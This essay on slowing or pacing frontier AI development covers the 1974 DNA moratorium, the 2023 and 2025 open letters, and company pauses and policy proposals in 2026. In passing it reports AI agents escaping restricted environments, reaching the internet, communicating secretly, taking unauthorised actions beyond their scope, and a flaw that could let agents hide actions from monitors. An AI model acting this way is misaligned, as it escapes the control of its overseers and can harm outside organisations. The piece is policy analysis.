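Amodei wants developers to slow down now, but thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. He writes that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

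In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down, and that societies had held back other promising technologies, including some kinds of genetic research.

An early pause has one clear advantage, because what people learn during it can protect every later model. In Gan's paper on ceilings and deadlines, a late pause can't undo the danger people have already faced. Suppose a quarter of the total danger comes before the date of a possible late pause and three-quarters comes after it. A late pause that halves the remaining danger removes 37.5% of the total. An early pause can match that by reducing all the danger by 37.5% rather than 50%, so the research done during it can be a quarter less effective.

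Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that early research is much less effective than that. He is right that no 2023 model could have shown what hundreds of cooperating agents would do to fool a scorer. But researchers were already studying reward hacking in 2016 with far weaker programs, so he probably understates what they could have learned. Governments could also have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres or track chips, which doesn't require strong models. But if people had paused in 2023 and seen no benefit, they might have been less willing to pause again in 2026.

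Bostrom prefers an even later pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general AI but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it in the research. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there for a few months or years, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the plan assumes this faster progress, and it requires developers to recognise the right moment and stop when competition is most intense, with a possibly dangerous system already running on their computers.

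A later pause might be easier to agree on. According to a summary of an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that if progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. If AI improves suddenly, they may get the evidence too late to act on it.

The Institute for Progress suggests preparing now to slow down and deciding later whether to do it. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research. Fist and Khan, who wrote the report, are unsure how much this automation will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be, so they look for measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's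 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly concludes that the possibility of extreme risks justifies preparing now, even though experts disagree about how likely those risks are.

People who disagree about the danger can still support preparation. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may consider preparation a small precaution worth taking, and someone who puts it at 50% needs the tools anyway. In their second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan add that a government without a plan might respond to a public backlash with badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

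The disadvantage is that a government may keep preparing instead of acting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, although more preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. If so, a government that keeps preparing is in practice choosing to let development continue at full speed. It could guard against this by saying in advance what would make it act, such as a model that can do nearly all of a developer's research, or another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

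## Who has slowed down so far, and what happened?

In 1974 biologists stopped some of their experiments for seven months, and as far as anyone knows, none of them broke the pause. When tens of thousands of people asked AI developers for a similar pause in 2023, no developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, but only for days or weeks at a time, and each decided for itself when to resume. Outsiders have had to take most of this voluntary restraint on trust.

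### The moratorium of 1974

The Asilomar conference centre, where the Future of Life Institute drew up its AI principles in 2017, was already famous for a meeting of biologists in February 1975. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off.

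In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the most practical way of doing such work. Most other research with DNA could go on.

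The moratorium ended at Asilomar, where about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists present, agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Fairly safe experiments needed little more than ordinary care, while riskier ones needed a secure laboratory and a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them as years passed without an accident.

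This promise was easy to keep. It covered a few experiments and was likely to end with a meeting that the same letter had called for. The people who asked for it were giving up their own work, and few laboratories had mastered the technique. Anyone who broke the promise would have gained little, because biologists make their careers by publishing, and publishing a forbidden result would have exposed them.

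Hardly anyone was making money from the method yet, either. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year, while racing a group at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of DNA that the government had not yet certified. This broke a rule that could cost the team its funding, although scientists had earlier kept to a moratorium that carried no penalty.

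In some ways AI should be easier to restrain. Only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than a few test tubes. But a company can sell a model without revealing how it trained it, so it could cheat without exposing itself. A delay can also cost its investors billions. And AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because there is no version of a very capable model that everyone agrees is safe to experiment on.

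### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if developers did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

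No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have met part of the demand by following its own schedule. Gates declined to sign because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Musk launched a competing developer, xAI, later that year.

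Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought that alignment might take decades and that the pause should have no end date. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru thought the letter drew attention to science fiction and away from harms AI was already causing. A year later, the institute observed that companies had responded by investing vast sums in the infrastructure for larger models.

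Berg and his colleagues had asked other scientists to join them in deferring certain experiments. Most signers of the 2023 letter were not training frontier models, and most of the people who were did not sign. This probably explains more of the difference in outcome than the letters' wording does.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Making the ban's end depend on these conditions avoids one weakness of the 2023 letter, which gave no reason to think that six months would be enough. But a developer could accept the ban and continue nearly all its work, because the statement gives no way to tell when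 a training run is likely to produce a superintelligence.

### What stopped in 2026

Developers discussed slowing down before they did it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had published a report the day before Anthropic's statement, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

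The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, brought the two companies closer together. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. The letter asked for the government's help with pacing and did not oblige its signatories to stop anything.

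| Announced or reported in 2026 | Who | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of four leading developers | A series of incidents with AI agents | Nothing | Not applicable | OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own on 31 August |
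| 31 August | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by its models in security tests | Outside cyberattack evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
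| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Its planned October release | No end date reported at the time | Google announced a new model two days later |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A decision to require better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | As above |

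OpenAI's August pause was partial from the start. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen the places where it trains and tests models and extend its monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), smaller training runs restarted while the largest was still on hold.

The September pause covered more work but was shorter. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it found no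 route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These are useful results for 11 days, but they also show how poor the containment had been, even after the company spent August strengthening it.

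The companies used the time mostly to improve security. OpenAI introduced alerts that reach its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model if nobody resolves the problem, according to Nolan. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These measures make misbehaving agents easier to catch, but they do much less to stop developers from training such agents. Progress on prevention is harder to show after a few weeks.

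Unlike the earlier delays, Anthropic's delay in November was not a response to an incident, according to the company. Amodei moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its general abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to alignment, safety and security, that more than 100 other employees are following them, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei admits they will recover some of the lost time.

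### What the other developers did

Rivals did not visibly wait for either company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, with access restricted at first. xAI had released Grok 4.6 in August. In China, DeepSeek published an experimental model in August and Xiaomi released a leading open-weight model in September.

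Google, xAI and the main Chinese developers have not announced a training pause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Meta is a partial exception. Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These releases show that restraint by one company did not lead the others to hold back what they had ready. They don't prove that the rivals exploited the pauses, because a company that launches a model in September has usually been training it for months and would probably have launched it anyway. The effect of a training pause would also appear months later, when the model that the company was not training would have been ready.

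The companies lost little time directly. OpenAI's two general training pauses came to 25 days, about a seventh of the pause the 2023 letter had asked for. Anthropic's six weeks come to about a quarter of it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point about the race, but it is little help in judging whether six weeks is long enough for the safety work.

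Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recalls that the company held back Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead as a result. Holding back a finished model delays sales, but the company can still use the model in its own research. Delaying pretraining slows the research as well, though customers don't see any loss. The post notes that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

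### Could anyone check?

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders relying on that announcement would have believed for three weeks that training had not resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, a delay like this can be enough to undermine restraint, because a rival can't respond to a change it hasn't seen.

Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, that outsiders won't necessarily see the training start, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. But the company had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the blogger believes the delay is real.

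It is less clear what the pause changed. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training. If so, it would have done little pretraining in those weeks anyway. Another commenter replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake, because an employee could expose it. Neither commenter has evidence, but an outside inspector with access to the schedule and the computer logs could probably find out in a day.

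Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune in September that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted pacing that others could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Inspectors on the staff

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed one way to provide this. Each leading developer would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

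An ordinary audit covers what the company hands over on a particular date. Someone who reads internal messages and sees the computing schedule every day could notice a secret training run or a warning that managers had ignored. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have made managers take the agents' unauthorised messages seriously.

Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. The early evidence on access is mixed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified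 the fixes.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the promise of embedded evaluators excellent but says companies have not given them the full access employees have. He thinks this is partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they publish.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

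In the second step of Amodei's plan, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. He concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to agree to slow down together. Since 1890, US law has banned agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, because firms that agree to produce less can charge more. Anthropic can delay a model by itself without breaking this law, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that none of them would release a better model before June, customers would lose the benefit of competition, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel.

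Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The case for pacing AI development rests on a very similar claim. Companies can usually share safety research or agree on technical standards with less legal risk, but an agreement on speed would be much safer for them if Congress or a government agency authorised it.

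The law therefore makes it hardest for developers to take the approach that models of racing support, which is to hold back on condition that their rivals do too. OpenAI and Anthropic can each announce a pause and hope that others follow, but they cannot safely sign a contract with each other to pause.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, proposing five principles for a federal law. The first three concern risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. The fourth would limit how fast AI improves itself, and the fifth how fast the most capable models advance in general.

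For the fourth, he suggests that a much more capable model should not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period considerably. UA.News reports that the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety work, and that Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The delay is shorter than the waiting period, because researchers can carry on with the old model. Suppose the new model would make them *k* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they do work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model, so the wait costs them *w*(1 - 1/*k*) days:

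| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule has little effect while AI helps researchers only a little, and more as that help grows. It would be most useful in the extreme case where each model could build the next in a day. A 90-day wait would then still limit a developer to about four generations a year, unless the older model built the next one before the wait ended. A 14-day wait would allow about 24.

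Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version by itself, as an experiment. The company decides which of its models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, and Tech Trenches regards the line between safety and capabilities research as the weak point. An embedded evaluator could check how Anthropic draws that line, but would still need a definition of safety research.

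For the fifth principle, Amodei considers two kinds of law. One would limit the computing power that a company devotes to making AI more capable. The other, which he prefers, would forbid a company to train or use models beyond a certain ability until it had suitable safeguards, and an agency would set the thresholds. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but the same amount of it produces more ability each year. A limit on ability follows the danger more closely, if ability can be measured well.

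### OpenAI's answer

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They present limits on superintelligence as a way to keep AI useful to people, and say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles. There should be limits, which can rise over time, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new threshold of ability. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it.

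The first principle addresses an old problem, which Altman and Brockman accept, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if people could no longer understand it. Work on the off-switch game raises a similar concern, because a machine that knows much more than its makers may have less reason to defer to them.

OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and a lower number is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. If the model gives each of those words a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it gives each a probability of 1, its perplexity is 1.

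Perplexity depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word counts as one piece, the perplexity is 16. If the model splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, though the model predicts the word equally well. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which rely on its internal code.

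Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people" because fairly small language models can beat people on it without being superintelligent. In 2022, researchers at Redwood found in experiments that even such models, which were plainly not superintelligent, predicted the next piece of text better than people did. Perplexity may still be useful for tracking progress within one company. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI will publish its results despite their commercial sensitivity.

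The essay also argues that common rules would allow progress without putting more careful developers "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following similar standards. Its proposal would not yet solve this problem because, as Diario TI points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

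### What is binding?

The pauses were all voluntary, and no law requires the 60-to-90-day waiting period or OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their promises about evaluators at any time. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is no stronger. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It does include Meta and xAI, which have shown less interest in pacing, and Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation. An auditor can help a company keep its own rules, but auditing does not itself limit how fast the company may go.

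Some binding rules exist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit the pace of development. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy rules like this with paperwork alone. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another that it actually uses.

### Too little or too much?

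Olle Häggström, already a critic of arguments for accelerating AI, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought the proposal amounted to slowing down to 50, though he believed the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes his estimate of the reduced speed from 50 to 85.

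He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days if no work got done during the waits. If researchers kept working with the older model, and the new one would have doubled their speed, the delay would be only 42 days. On the same assumption, six waits of 90 days would add about nine months, but Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his rivals have to as well.

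Häggström thinks someone who may be about to destroy the world should unconditionally delay doing so. He supports SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, argues the opposite with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic makes things worse by leaving the race.

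That conclusion assumes that nobody follows Anthropic's example. Suppose its departure had a probability *q* of persuading governments to stop everyone, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then give a 60% + (35% × *q*) chance of a good outcome, which is better than the 80% from staying in the race if *q* is above about 57%. If a world led by Anthropic's rivals had a 75% chance of going well, instead of 60%, *q* would only need to be above 25%. The case for staying therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which its leaders are badly placed to judge impartially.

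Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would still be undesirable if every developer in the world joined it. He adds that Amodei has not explained why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong.

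People who doubt that OpenAI's proposal would restrain anything have received it just as coolly. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about Altman's concern. The sarcasm is a little unfair after a year in which OpenAI twice stopped training, but if limits rise with developers' confidence, and developers judge that confidence themselves, the limits could rise very fast.

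People who fear losing the race object that even these steps help rivals. Trump's worry about China has some basis, since Amodei himself puts American developers at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. This delay affects only one company, and Amodei wants the United States to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

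Others suspect the leading companies of writing rules to protect their position. UA.News reported that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised revisions, including to how federal rules would affect state laws. In his November essay, Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok responds to the suspicion by arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while this debate is taking place in public.

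The accusation fits costly audits and licences better than it fits the waiting period. If the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would have to wait and a company catching up would not, so the rule would shrink the leader's advantage.

Amodei has said that the delay will continue beyond January if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security. Anthropic's decision then will be more informative than its decision to delay for six weeks, when it could roughly predict the effect on its competitive position. If it misses its own security standard, it will have to choose between keeping the standard and keeping up with competitors. If it starts training on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether it met the standard or lowered it.
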